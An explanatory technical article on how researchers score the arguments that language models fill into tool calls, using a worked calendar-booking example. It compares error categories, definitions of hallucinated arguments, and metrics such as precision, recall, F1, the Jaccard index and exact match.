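# Measuring whether language models fill in tool-call arguments correctly

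## Tool calls, schemas and reference answers

Tool calling, also known as function calling, lets a large language model use other software, for example to look up a price, query a database, send an email or add an appointment to a calendar. The model itself only produces text, so it writes a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and named arguments with values, and a separate program carries it out. A wrong value in the call leads to a wrong action. Researchers measure how well models fill in arguments by giving a model a request and some tools, then scoring the call it writes. Scoring takes some care because a call can satisfy all of the tool's formal rules and still contain a wrong value, such as the wrong hour for an appointment.

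### How a model calls a tool

*How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents tool use as a contract. The application's developer defines the available operations and the shape of their inputs, and the model decides when to call them and with what arguments. The model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation.

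OpenAI's guide *Function calling* breaks tool calling into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and the tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call. The application runs its own code on the arguments, then sends the output back to the model, and the model writes a final answer or makes further calls. In the guide's running example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls `get_weather` with "Paris" as the location, the application's code returns a temperature of 25 degrees, and the model puts that in a sentence.

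Throughout this exchange, the model works from a description of the tool. OpenAI inserts the descriptions into the system message, the block of instructions that accompanies the user's words, in a syntax it has trained the model on. Claude also receives the description and the returned results, but not the tool's code. If that code handles an odd value unexpectedly, the model can find out only by calling the tool with that value, and only if the result reveals the problem.

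The format of a tool call varies slightly between companies. A common standard is the Model Context Protocol, which lets any application connect a model to tools that someone else hosts. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) specifies that the application first requests a list of tools from a server, and later sends the server the name of the chosen tool and an object containing the arguments. Both messages are in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values.

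### What a schema fixes and what it leaves open

A tool's schema is its machine-readable description. It defines the tool's parameters, the type of each (text, whole number, true or false), and which are required. A parameter is a slot in the schema, while an argument is a name and value that the model writes. Developers usually write schemas in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing what a JSON document may contain. They can also use it to restrict a parameter to a fixed list of values, a numeric range or a text pattern.

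Two JSON Schema defaults affect scoring. According to the JSON Schema reference page *object*, a parameter is optional unless the schema includes it in the `required` list. An argument whose name isn't in the schema also passes validation unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false, so a call with a made-up argument name can still be valid.

OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's output follow the schema. The developer must forbid properties that the schema doesn't list and mark every parameter as required, and makes a parameter optional by allowing it to be `null`. A model in strict mode therefore writes `"location": null` where it would otherwise leave the location out. JSON Schema distinguishes a null property from an absent one, but a scorer that compares models with and without strict mode has to treat them as the same.

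Much of what a caller needs to know does not fit into a schema. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a tool that creates support tickets, with a required title and several optional parameters. The schema defines the due date only as text, so it is unclear whether the tool expects "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". The schema also doesn't specify when to fill in the contact details of the person who reported the problem. Developers put such conventions into prose descriptions or sample calls, which the model can read but an ordinary validator cannot enforce.

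### Choosing the tool and filling in its arguments

A model responding to a request makes several decisions, and it can get one right and the next wrong. *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark for tracing the source of errors, separates whether the request needs a tool, which tool it needs, and what arguments the call should carry. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests only the arguments, with the tool already chosen. The model receives the tool's schema, an instruction in ordinary language and the outputs of any earlier calls. It must produce arguments that comply with the schema and whose values agree with a reference. An evaluator can create much the same situation with a setting in OpenAI's interface that forces the model to call one named function.

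To fill in arguments, the model decides which optional parameters the request calls for, then finds a value for each argument it writes. Yu and colleagues name three things that make this hard in practice. Some parameters are objects nested several layers deep. Some become required only when another parameter takes a certain value. And some values are missing from the user's request because they are in the output of an earlier call. In their cloud-networking data, for example, one tool returns a network's identifier, which the next tool needs as input.

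### A calendar booking

None of those complications arises in the following constructed example, which makes the scoring easier to see. A calendar program offers one tool, `create_event`. Its required parameters are `title` and `start`. Its optional parameters are `duration_minutes`, `location`, `time_zone` and `notify`, the last of which switches on a notification. The user asks for a dentist appointment on 9 March 2027 at 14:00, for 30 minutes, at Hill Street Clinic. The model writes this call:

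```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Dentist appointment",
    "start": "2027-03-09T15:00",
    "duration_minutes": 30,
    "notify": true,
    "priority": "high"
  }
}
```

The model picked the right tool, so the call's errors are all in its arguments. The table shows these arguments next to the correct ones.

| Name | In the schema | Correct call | Model's call |
|---|---|---|---|
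| `title` | required | Dentist appointment | Dentist appointment |
| `start` | required | 9 March 2027, 14:00 | 9 March 2027, 15:00 |
| `duration_minutes` | optional | 30 | 30 |
| `location` | optional | Hill Street Clinic | left out |
| `time_zone` | optional | left out | left out |
| `notify` | optional | left out | true |
| `priority` | not defined | left out | high |

The model wrote two arguments correctly and gave a third the wrong value. It left out one it should have included and added two that nobody asked for. One of these, `priority`, is not a parameter of the tool.

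### Why the faulty call may still run

Suppose the calendar program receives this call. The title and start are present, the values have the right types, and 15:00 is a valid time for an appointment. If the program ignores unrecognized argument names, it creates the event and reports success, and its reply doesn't show that the appointment is an hour late.

The Model Context Protocol distinguishes protocol errors, for an unknown tool or a malformed request, from tool execution errors, for problems such as a date in the wrong format or a value out of range. Tool execution errors go back to the model so that it can correct the call. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal that shaped this rule, describes a flight-booking tool whose code rejects departure dates in the past. JSON Schema cannot express that check, because it depends on today's date,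 but the program can make it and return a message with the current date. A model that had booked the dentist for March 2025 might get such a message and try again. The calendar program could not catch the 15:00 start with a similar rule, because that time is wrong only given the user's sentence, which the program does not receive.

Real services can be even more permissive. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four queries to a commercial people-search service, varying only how they wrote two of the arguments. A search for the seniority "vp" found thousands of people, while one for "vice_president" found none because the service did not use that term. When they wrote a range of company sizes with a hyphen instead of the expected comma, the service dropped the filter and returned exactly as many results as it did with no range. All four replies had the standard HTTP success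 code.

The same researchers also sent five services a parameter that the schema did not declare. Four ignored it and returned normal results, and one rejected it. Five services are far too few to estimate a general rate, and the researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose system they used to reach the services. Still, the results suggest that whether the `priority` argument stops the booking or is silently ignored depends on the service that receives it.

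### The reference call

Because a successful run is only weak evidence that the arguments are correct, a scorer needs a record of what the user wanted, in a form that a program can compare with the model's output. This record is called the reference call, and it consists of the call or set of acceptable calls that the evaluation treats as correct. Many papers call it the ground truth or gold answer.

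*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for tool calling. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial port, reproduces one complete item. The user describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has a tool named `calc_binomial_probability` with three required parameters: `n` (number of trials), `k` (number of successes) and `p` (probability of success). The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

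Each of those parameters has one right value, but a calendar title can have several. "Dentist" would serve the user as well as "Dentist appointment". *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) describes how BFCL handles such cases by checking each value against a set of allowed answers. The paper also notes that a correct value need not appear in the dialogue, because it may be a default, an inference or a reformatted value. In the calendar example, the correct start is "2027-03-09T14:00", which the user never typed.

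A reference also specifies which optional arguments belong in the call. The reference for the dentist appointment includes the duration and location because the user gave them, and omits `time_zone` and `notify` because the user did not mention them. Adding a notification therefore counts against the model, even though the user might find it helpful. An evaluator who wanted to accept the notification would have to change the reference.

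It matters who writes the reference answers. According to Yu and colleagues, an expert who knows the tool has to write and check each answer field by field, which makes references expensive and keeps most collections small. A cheaper way is to have a language model write them. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a test of voice assistants, did this and then had two human annotators check about 9% of the items. The faults they found were typically differences in how specific the answer was, such as a reference that named the city of Chennai when the more precise answer was Velachery, a neighbourhood in it.

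Evaluators can also generate the request and the reference together from a template, but the two can end up contradicting each other, which is easy to miss. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an audit that found stored reference calls often contradicted their requests. The generating program had picked random values for the request, then picked again for the reference instead of reusing the first set. Appointment dates were among the values that differed, so a model that booked the requested date would have been marked wrong. The paper also set aside tasks whose requests did not determine an answer, including those that said "tomorrow" and some underspecified calendar tasks. The dentist request avoids that problem by giving a full date.

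Some benchmark makers now check their references before scoring any model against them. *PluginEval* had three human reviewers check a sample of its reference annotations, then audited the judge that attributes errors to models.

### Where a scorer can look

If the reference is sound, the most direct method is to compare the model's call with it part by part, without running anything. Patil and colleagues do this by parsing each call into an abstract syntax tree, the structured form in which a compiler represents code. Since no tool has to run, they can extend the method to thousands of functions. For the dentist appointment, the comparison finds all the faults: the wrong hour, the missing clinic and the two additions. Evaluators sort such faults into categories and summarize the counts in scores such as precision, recall or exact match. They choose separately how strictly to compare values,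 which can determine whether "Dentist" passes.

A scorer can also check the call against the schema alone. The validator in *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for tool calls, checks that every required field is present and that the call contains no undefined fields, then compares each value with the declared type and with any limits, permitted values or text patterns. These checks need no reference answer, so a developer can run them on live traffic. In the example, they would catch only `priority`, because the clinic is optional, `notify` is a legitimate parameter with a legitimate value, and 15:00 is as valid a start as 14:00. *Gecko* supplements these fixed rules with an optional check by a language model, which also reads the prose descriptions in the schema.

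The last option is to check the effect of running the call. *WorkBench* (2024) places the model in a simulated office with five databases, including a calendar with 300 events. Each task comes with a function that returns the correct changes to those databases. If the task is to cancel the next meeting with Carlos, the correct outcome is a calendar without that meeting. The scorer compares the final state of the databases with this outcome and ignores the steps the model took. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) points out that this lets an agent recover from its own mistakes. A model that booked the dentist for 15:00 instead of 14:00 and then corrected it would pass on the start time, whereas comparing its first call with the reference would mark the start time as wrong.

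Scoring by effect still depends on an answer key, now for the outcome instead of the call, and *WorkBench Revisited* corrects some of the original *WorkBench* key. Scoring this way also gives less information about the arguments themselves. Yu and colleagues criticize τ-bench, another agent benchmark, for this, because a wrong argument there shows up only through the final outcome of the task. Scoring by effect can also detect only what the simulation records. An event in the *WorkBench* calendar has an identifier, a name, a participant's email address, a start time and a duration, but no field for a place, so the check would not detect the missing Hill Street Clinic.

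## Missing, illegal, unnecessary and wrong-valued arguments

A scorer can sort most of the faults in a call by comparing argument names before it looks at any values. It needs three sets: G, the names the model generated; R, the names in the reference call; and S, the names the schema permits. For the dentist appointment, they are:

- G = {`title`, `start`, `duration_minutes`, `notify`, `priority`}
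- R = {`title`, `start`, `duration_minutes`, `location`}
- S = {`title`, `start`, `duration_minutes`, `location`, `time_zone`, `notify`}

Missing arguments are the names in R but not in G, written R \ G. Unexpected arguments are those in G but not in R, written G \ R. An unexpected argument is illegal if its name is not in the schema S, and unnecessary if its name is in S but the task did not call for it. The scorer can compare values only for names in both G and R.

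| Category | Definition | In the calendar call |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | R \ G | `location` |
| Unexpected | G \ R | `notify`, `priority` |
| Illegal | unexpected and not in S | `priority` |
| Unnecessary | unexpected and in S | `notify` |
| Wrong value | in both G and R, values disagree | `start` |
| Correct | in both G and R, values agree | `title`, `duration_minutes` |

The remaining parameter, `time_zone`, is in S but in neither of the other sets, so leaving it out was correct. The scorer doesn't check the value "high" because the reference has no `priority` to compare it with.

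In *Benchmarking LLMs in Web API Integration Tasks*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025) present WAPIIBench, which uses the same four name categories, among other measures, to score code that sends requests to services such as Google Calendar and Slack. The categories are harder to apply in one version of the test, where the model also has to choose the operation. If the model had called a `create_reminder` tool that has no `location` parameter, for example, `location` would be in the reference call but illegal in the model's call. Maninger and colleagues report illegal arguments for the version in which they supply the correct operation.

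Which arguments count as missing depends on whether there is a reference. *RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) checks calls using only the schema and the user's request, so it can find a missing argument only if the schema requires it.

Other evaluations define these categories differently. *ToolScan* (2024), a benchmark that sorts tool-use errors into seven types, counts a missing required argument as an incorrect value, so its figure for incorrect values combines two categories that the table separates.

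### Cases at the borders

If the model had written `duration_minute` instead of `duration_minutes`, with the value 30, the misspelt name would be illegal because it is not in S, and the correct name would be missing because it is not in G. The scorer would count two errors and give no credit for the 30.

Garimella and colleagues distinguish misspelled argument names from invented ones. For each name outside the schema, they compute its similarity to the closest permitted name on a scale from 0 to 1. A name that scores at least 0.8 has "drifted", unless the model also wrote the permitted name correctly. Any other undefined name is "spurious". Both kinds fail the check, but they lead to different correction messages. The comparison uses only spelling, so it would class `length` as spurious even though a person would recognize the intended argument. It could also match a name to the wrong argument.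 In a call for a dentist appointment, `time` probably stands for `start`, but its spelling is closer to `time_zone`.

An argument that repeats a default value is another awkward case. If the calendar sends no notification unless asked, writing `"notify": false` has the same effect as leaving `notify` out, but comparing the name sets still classifies it as unnecessary. An evaluator can avoid the penalty by filling the documented defaults into both calls before comparing them, or by writing a reference that accepts either form. Neither fix helps with defaults that the model has to guess. If a model adds `"time_zone": "Europe/London"`, the guess may match the user's settings, but it could put the appointment at the wrong time if the user is travelling.

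Sometimes the model finds the right value but puts it under the wrong name. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who wants the threads on page 5 of a message board. The model called `get_threads` with `page_size` set to 5, and the tool rejected the call because it had no such parameter. Comparing the sets of names earns the model no credit for taking the 5 from the user's request. The mistake would have been harder to notice if the tool had defined both `page` and `page_size`. The call would have run and perhaps returned five threads from the first page, and a scorer would have recorded `page_size` as unnecessary and `page` as missing.

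A web request can carry arguments in its address, headers or body, and a name that is legal in one part can be illegal in another. WAPIIBench's reference answers record headers, body and query string (the name-value pairs at the end of the address) separately. In the Google Calendar interface, `timeZone` belongs in the body of a request to create a calendar, so a model that puts it in the query string has written one illegal argument and left out one that it needed. The sets can still be compared if each element pairs a location with a name. For nested objects, the path to the argument replaces the location.

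A service may also accept the same information in two places. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) show an example in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, where an Instagram operation lists two optional ways to send credentials, an access token in the query string or an authorization header. Scoring against a reference answer that includes only one of them would penalize a valid alternative. In the researchers' original benchmark, task descriptions could name the authentication method where a service offered several, and the researchers checked by hand that each task had a single correct answer.

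The hardest cases are parameters whose status depends on other values. For example, `create_event` might have another parameter, `notify_minutes_before`, that is required only when `notify` is true. The reference for the dentist appointment would contain neither parameter, so R \ G would not include `notify_minutes_before`. Yet the model's call, with `"notify": true`, would lack an argument that the tool requires. A validator that implements the rule would catch this error, which a scorer using only the name sets would miss.

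Whether an argument is legal can also depend on the values of other arguments. In another case from Xiong and colleagues, a user asks for the top searches related to "Bitcoin" worldwide. The model sets `region` to "world", which the tool rejects, and then to the literal word "COUNTRY". The error message states that `region` works only with certain settings of `data_type`. The model leaves `data_type` unchanged, tries "US", gets another rejection and gives up. For this tool, whether `region` belongs in S depends on the rest of the call, so S is not a fixed list. Maninger and colleagues found similar rules in WAPIIBench's free-text parameter descriptions, where their automatic check could not apply them.

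### Five failure patterns and their triggers

Xiong and colleagues arrived at similar categories by examining a model's tool calls. They ran ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, on queries from an existing benchmark and had three annotators label the faults in its arguments. The annotators compared each new label with the earlier ones and continued until they found no further patterns in new data. They ended with five patterns, after revising the categories until their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, exceeded 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

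| Pattern | Closest category above | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | missing | The user asks about the gender of an Alex from the United States, and the call leaves out the country |
| Redundant information | unnecessary | The user asks for jobs in technology, and the call restricts the search to the United States |
| Hallucination name | illegal | `page_size` in a tool without that parameter |
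| Task deviation | wrong value that departs from the request | The user asks for the first three papers on dark matter, and the call supplies the paper IDs "0,1,2,3" |
| Specification mismatch | wrong value that breaks the documented type, range or format | `region` set to "world" |

The useful addition is the split of wrong values into task deviations and specification mismatches. In the calendar example, 15:00 is a task deviation, while a start of "9 March, 2pm" would be a specification mismatch if the tool accepted only the standard date format. A validator might catch the mismatch but not the deviation.

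The examples also show that such categories are hard to apply consistently. The user who asked for three papers never mentioned IDs. Unless the reference call contained a list of IDs, comparing argument names would class the ID argument as unnecessary, not as wrong-valued. Two annotators could reasonably disagree about it, which would change the count in each category but not the number of faulty calls.

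To find what causes each pattern, the researchers next took 600 runs from each of four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus) and used the original correct behaviour as the reference. They altered each run in 15 ways, changing one input at a time, which gave 9,000 altered cases per model.

Six of the changes altered the tool's documentation by removing the descriptions of required parameters, removing the usage examples, substituting descriptions from unrelated tools, swapping the descriptions of two parameters, reordering the parameters, or giving them the wrong data types. Four altered the user's query by deleting the first or the last piece of parameter information, replacing values with roundabout phrases, or adding similar-looking distractions. The other five altered the output of earlier tools by replacing the field names with meaningless labels, changing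 their capitalization or punctuation style (two variants), adding a prefix to identifiers, or breaking the JSON format.

Deleting information from the query caused the most task deviation, in 42% to 59% of cases depending on the model and on which piece was deleted. The models usually made up a value and called the tool anyway. Some deletions did no harm because the information was still elsewhere in the sentence, such as when a query lost the code "ja" but still mentioned Japanese. In other cases the model called a second tool to look up what was missing.

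Wrong data types in the documentation caused the most specification mismatches, in 20% to 24% of cases, compared with no more than about 7% under any other change. Removing the descriptions of required parameters raised the rate of missing information, most of all in ToolLLaMA-v2, where it reached 22%. Changes to earlier tool outputs generally had smaller effects, although broken JSON led to missing arguments in about 9% of cases for each of the two OpenAI models.

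The rate of undefined names, by contrast, stayed below 4% for every model under every change. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this failure comes mainly from the models and not from their inputs. That is plausible, but with so few cases the experiment had little power to detect an effect of the inputs.

The other rates also need some caution, because the published results include no rerun with unaltered inputs. When the researchers changed only the field names to camel case (`eventTitle` instead of `event_title`, for example), GPT-3.5-Turbo showed task deviation in 19% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 20%, compared with less than 1% for ToolLLaMA-v2. Some of those failures may be ordinary variation between two runs of the same model.

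All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The study also covers only English queries and single-turn requests. The links between causes and error patterns carry over better, and developers can use them to trace failures. Many type errors suggest a problem with the documentation, and many plausible but unrequested values suggest that queries leave something out. Xiong and colleagues recommend checking data types before running a call, standardizing the format of tool outputs and writing error messages that help the model correct itself.

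### What counts as a hallucinated argument

Many papers report how often models "hallucinate" arguments, but they use the word differently. Often it means an argument whose name the schema does not define. Xiong and colleagues, *ToolScan* and the WAPIIBench team all use it this way. In their 2026 paper, Maninger and colleagues add that it covers any mismatch with the specification, even a misspelling of an otherwise correct name.

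Other papers focus on the argument's value. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) calls a value hallucinated if the user never supplied it, explicitly or implicitly, even if the value is factually correct. Missing arguments and formatting errors do not count as hallucinations. If a user says "tomorrow" and the model copies that word into a field that needs a full date, the paper treats the value as grounded but badly formatted.

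Vijayvargiya and Lokesh label calls automatically. A simulated user reveals a request bit by bit, while a hidden list tracks which parameters the user has given information for. If the user has said only "I want to fly to Sydney", the list includes the destination but not the departure city or date, so a call that fills in a date gets the label "ungrounded". The automatic labels agreed with human ones 89% of the time, and a human annotator corrected the labels in the test data.

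Even this narrow definition leaves some cases unclear. If a user says "2 PM" but the tool needs a date and time in one value, the time comes from the user and the model makes up the date. If a user asks the model to send an email about some topic, the model has to compose the subject line and body. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh note that human judges might accept the composed text, but their own detector flags it. Garimella and colleagues, who also measure hallucinated values, leave out cases such as a stock ticker that the model infers from a company's name.

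*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) gives a factory example of the same fault. Someone asked an agent about quality problems at a bonding station. The agent called the right tool with a plausible but made-up identifier, and the database returned no rows. The agent then reported that no problems had occurred and that quality was excellent. Every argument name in such a call can be legal, so a study that counts only undefined names could miss the hallucination.

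*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) removes one required piece of information from a request and tests whether the model is more likely to ask a follow-up question or call the tool anyway. The paper describes calling the tool anyway as hallucinating a parameter. The test is multiple choice and compares the probabilities the model assigns to four prepared responses, so it doesn't inspect arguments the model writes itself. The dentist request could not lead to a hallucinated parameter in this sense, since the user gave both required values.

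The broadest definitions of hallucination cover nearly every fault. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) groups fabricated names with schema violations and incorrect values. *Phare* (2025), a safety test for language models, has a module on hallucination in tool calls that checks for missing, extraneous and incorrectly inferred arguments. These definitions lead to quite different judgments of the calendar call.

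| Meaning of "hallucinated" | Used by | Arguments it covers in the calendar call |
|---|---|---|
| Name not in the schema | Xiong and colleagues; Maninger and colleagues; *ToolScan* | `priority` |
| Value the user never supplied | Vijayvargiya and Lokesh | `notify`, `priority` |
| Fabricated name, schema violation or incorrect value | Qi and colleagues | `priority`, `start` |
| Missing, extraneous or incorrectly inferred argument | *Phare* | `location`, `notify`, `priority`, `start` |

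The wrong start time is not in the second row because the user did give a time. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's hidden list records whether information was available for a parameter, and getting available information wrong is a different mistake.

Rates from these papers would not be comparable even if the definitions matched, because the papers divide by different totals and use different kinds of requests. In their 2025 paper, Maninger and colleagues report illegal arguments as a share of all the arguments a model wrote. In their 2026 paper, they report the share of generated programs with at least one undefined parameter. The calendar call, with one illegal argument out of five, scores 20% by the first method and 100% by the second. Qi and colleagues calculate their rate of argument errors only over calls where the model chose the correct tool. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh deliberately use ambiguous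 requests, which make made-up values more likely. A figure such as "30% hallucinated arguments" therefore means little without the definition, the denominator and the kind of request.

### Whether an unnecessary argument is an error

An unnecessary argument, unlike an illegal one, doesn't violate the schema, so whether it is a mistake depends partly on the instructions. The WAPIIBench prompt tells models to leave out unnecessary parameters, so adding one violates the instruction. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) includes a sample correction that tells the model to keep only required parameters and those the query specified. An ordinary user who asks for a dentist appointment gives no such instruction, so an unnecessary argument is less clearly a mistake in that case.

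Some added arguments are harmless. Asana, a project-management service, accepts an optional `opt_pretty` parameter with every operation, which makes the response easier for a person to read and is meant for debugging. Maninger and colleagues found that models often used it when the prompt included documentation that listed it. Exact comparison counts an otherwise correct request as wrong if it includes `opt_pretty`, though the service would do the same work without it.

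Others change the result without causing an error. The job search that Xiong and colleagues describe returned a list of positions, and the user could not have known from the reply that the model had limited it to the United States. An unrequested cap on the number of results can hide relevant ones in the same way. In the calendar example, `"notify": true` might only put a reminder on the user's phone, or it might email everyone at the clinic, depending on how the program implements it.

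Xiong and colleagues also found that redundant information tended to occur with task deviation more than most other patterns did. More than half of their failed cases showed several patterns at once. They interpret this as one failure leading to another, although a confusing input could equally cause both.

A more direct test is to run the call with and without the extra argument and compare the effects. `opt_pretty` would pass this test, and the country restriction would usually fail. Like any scoring by effect, the test needs a safe copy of the tool that records everything the user cares about. Without one, an evaluator can still report unnecessary arguments separately from illegal ones and let readers decide how much they matter for a particular tool.

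Illegal arguments can also be harmless. *BatchDAG* (2026) describes a data-analysis system whose planning model often writes fields that do not exist, such as `output_mode`. Rather than keep adjusting the prompt, the developers wrote a filter that removes unknown fields before anything runs. Such a filter would delete `priority` from the calendar call. It would also delete a misspelt `duration_minute`, and the appointment would then get the calendar's default length.

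## Precision, recall, Jaccard index and exact match

Sorting arguments into categories describes one call well, but a benchmark may contain thousands, so evaluators turn the counts into summary scores. In the dentist appointment example, the model wrote five argument names (the set G), the reference call has four (the set R), and three names are in both.

Precision is the share of the model's arguments that belong in the call, here 3/5, so unexpected arguments lower it. Recall is the share of the reference arguments that the model wrote, here 3/4, and it falls when arguments are missing. Either score alone is easy to inflate. A model that filled in all six parameters of `create_event` would have perfect recall, and one that wrote only the title would have perfect precision.

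F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two than the ordinary average is. The call with only a title has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4, so its F1 is 0.40, while the ordinary average is 0.63. The Jaccard index is the number of names the two calls share divided by the number of distinct names across both calls, which is 3/6 for the dentist appointment.

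Precision, recall and the Jaccard index can be computed from argument names alone. To account for values, an evaluator can match whole name-value pairs or report conditional value accuracy, the share of correctly named arguments that also have the correct value. Exact match is 1 if the whole call agrees with the reference and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | Matching names | Matching name-value pairs |
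|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | matches / arguments written | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Recall | matches / reference arguments | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × matches / (arguments written + reference arguments) | 6/9 = 0.67 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Jaccard index | matches / distinct items in either call | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Conditional value accuracy | correct values / correct names | not applicable | 2/3 = 0.67 |
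| Exact match | 1 if everything agrees, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some evaluators compute recall over required parameters only, as Garimella and colleagues do in their schema check. The calendar call has both required parameter names, so it scores 2/2, even though the start time is wrong and the clinic is missing.

### Names or name-value pairs

The Jaccard index for pairs has a denominator of seven because `start` appears twice, once with 15:00 and once with 14:00. A scorer that matches pairs treats these as two unrelated items, so a wrong value counts as both an unexpected item and a missing one.

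F1 on pairs is higher when the model leaves an argument out than when it gives the argument a wrong value. If the model had left out `start`, it would have written four arguments, two of them correct, and its F1 on pairs would have risen from 0.44 to 0.50. Its F1 on names would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.50. Scoring the omission higher on pairs is reasonable for the start time, since the calendar would reject a call without one but would accept the wrong hour.

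For a single call, precision on names times conditional value accuracy equals precision on pairs (3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5), and the same holds for recall. The relationship also holds when scores are computed from counts added up over many calls, but only approximately for averages of per-call scores.

*Small Models, Big Tasks* (Kavathekar, Donakanti et al., 2025) reports the two components separately. Its Argument Completeness Score is F1 on argument names, and its Argument Value Correctness is conditional value accuracy. Both are averages over the functions that the model selected correctly, so choosing the wrong tool does not directly lower either score. The paper tested five small models on 5,000 requests. Phi-3-mini did best after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), scoring 0.97 for completeness and 0.92 for value correctness. The calendar call would happen to score 0.67 on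 both.

A score based only on argument names can mislead when models differ mainly in the values they fill in. In the WAPIIBench results that Maninger and colleagues published in 2026, Code Llama 7B had a slightly higher mean Jaccard index than StarCoder 3B (0.52 to 0.50) when the prompt supplied the correct operation. But only 5% of Code Llama's executable programs were fully correct, compared with 23% of StarCoder's. The Jaccard index here appears to cover only names. Conditional value accuracy, which the researchers report separately, was 0.73 for Code Llama and 0.93 for StarCoder, and this gap probably accounts for much of the difference in fully correct programs.

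Easy arguments can also raise the scores. Maninger and colleagues (2025) caution that the `Authorization` header may somewhat inflate their precision figures, because most operations require it and a model can get credit for including it without understanding the particular task.

### How F1 and the Jaccard index are related

For a single call, F1 determines the Jaccard index, so reporting both adds no information. Let m be the number of matches, g the number of arguments the model wrote and r the number in the reference. Then:

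- F1 = 2m / (g + r), so g + r = 2m / F1.
- Jaccard = m / (g + r − m), because adding g and r counts each match twice.
- Substituting for g + r gives Jaccard = m / (2m / F1 − m) = F1 / (2 − F1).

If m is 0, both scores are 0 and the formula still holds. The calendar call's F1 on names is 2/3, so its Jaccard index is (2/3) / (4/3) = 1/2, as in the table. The Jaccard index is never higher than F1, and the two scores always rank individual calls in the same order.

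F1 and the Jaccard index can rank models differently once an evaluator averages over calls. Suppose one model gets one of two calls completely right and the other completely wrong. Its mean F1 and mean Jaccard index are both 0.50. A second model writes five arguments in each call, and three of them match the five in the reference. Its F1 is 0.60 and its Jaccard index is 3/7, or 0.43, on both calls. The second model therefore has a higher mean F1 but a lower mean Jaccard index than the first.

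The Jaccard index rises slowly with F1 at first and then faster, so it gives relatively more weight to nearly perfect calls. The mean Jaccard index is therefore at least as high as the value the formula gives for the mean F1, and the two are equal only if every call has the same F1.

When GPT-4o also had to choose the operation on WAPIIBench, its mean precision was 0.88 and its mean recall 0.87. Their harmonic mean is an F1 of about 0.87, which converts to a Jaccard index of 0.78, but the reported mean Jaccard index is 0.82. Averaging F1 call by call could only give a lower F1, which would widen the gap between the converted and reported values.

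### Why exact match falls as calls get longer

Exact match requires every argument to be right, so a call with more arguments has more chances to fail. If a model gets each argument right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct call is 0.95 to the power of the number of arguments. That is about 81% for four arguments, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty, while the expected share of correct arguments stays at 95%.

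Errors are rarely independent, and exact match depends heavily on how they cluster. With ten arguments per call, each correct 95% of the time, exact match could be as high as 95% if all the errors fell in the same few calls, or as low as 50% if no call had more than one. Xiong and colleagues found that more than half of their failed cases showed several failure patterns at once, which suggests some clustering. In that case the simple power formula would underestimate exact match. But the formula also ignores added arguments, and a call with every reference argument correct isn't an exact match if the model adds `notify`.

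Kavathekar and colleagues found a similar drop. Fine-tuned Phi-3-mini scored 0.97 for argument names and 0.92 for argument values, but it produced a fully correct answer for only 83% of requests. Some requests in their data need several calls, all of which have to be right.

Looser scoring can produce a much bigger gap. *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025), a study of prompts for role-playing agents, reports argument accuracy of 0.231 by exact match and 0.643 with partial credit for the same configuration. Partial credit requires only one matching function or argument. The calendar call would earn it for the title alone, so many of the calls behind the 0.643 score could be mostly wrong.

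When a tool acts on whatever it receives, exact match is closer than partial scores to what a user cares about, since one wrong hour is enough to spoil a booking. But partial scores are more useful for diagnosis, because exact match gives a developer little help in finding the fault and treats a harmless extra argument, such as Asana's `opt_pretty`, the same as a wrong date.

### Nested objects and lists

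Some arguments are objects with their own fields, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count each object as one item or several. Suppose `create_event` took `location` as an object with a name, street, city and postcode. The reference call would have four items if the evaluator counted only top-level arguments, and seven if the evaluator flattened the object into pairs of paths and values, such as `location.city` with its value.

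If a model got everything right except the postcode, its recall on pairs would be 3/4 without flattening and 6/7 with it. If it left out the entire location, recall would still be 3/4 without flattening but would be 3/7 with it. Flattening gives credit for a nearly correct object, but it also gives deep objects more weight. An address with four fields counts four times as much as the start time, although the start time may matter more to the user.

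Lists cause a further problem if the path includes a position. Suppose the reference invites Ana and Ben, and the model invites Carl, Ana and Ben. Ana is in position 0 of one list and position 1 of the other, so a scorer that compares the lists position by position finds no matches, even though two of the three names are right. Comparing the lists as unordered sets avoids this, but it would wrongly ignore the order of a list of driving directions.

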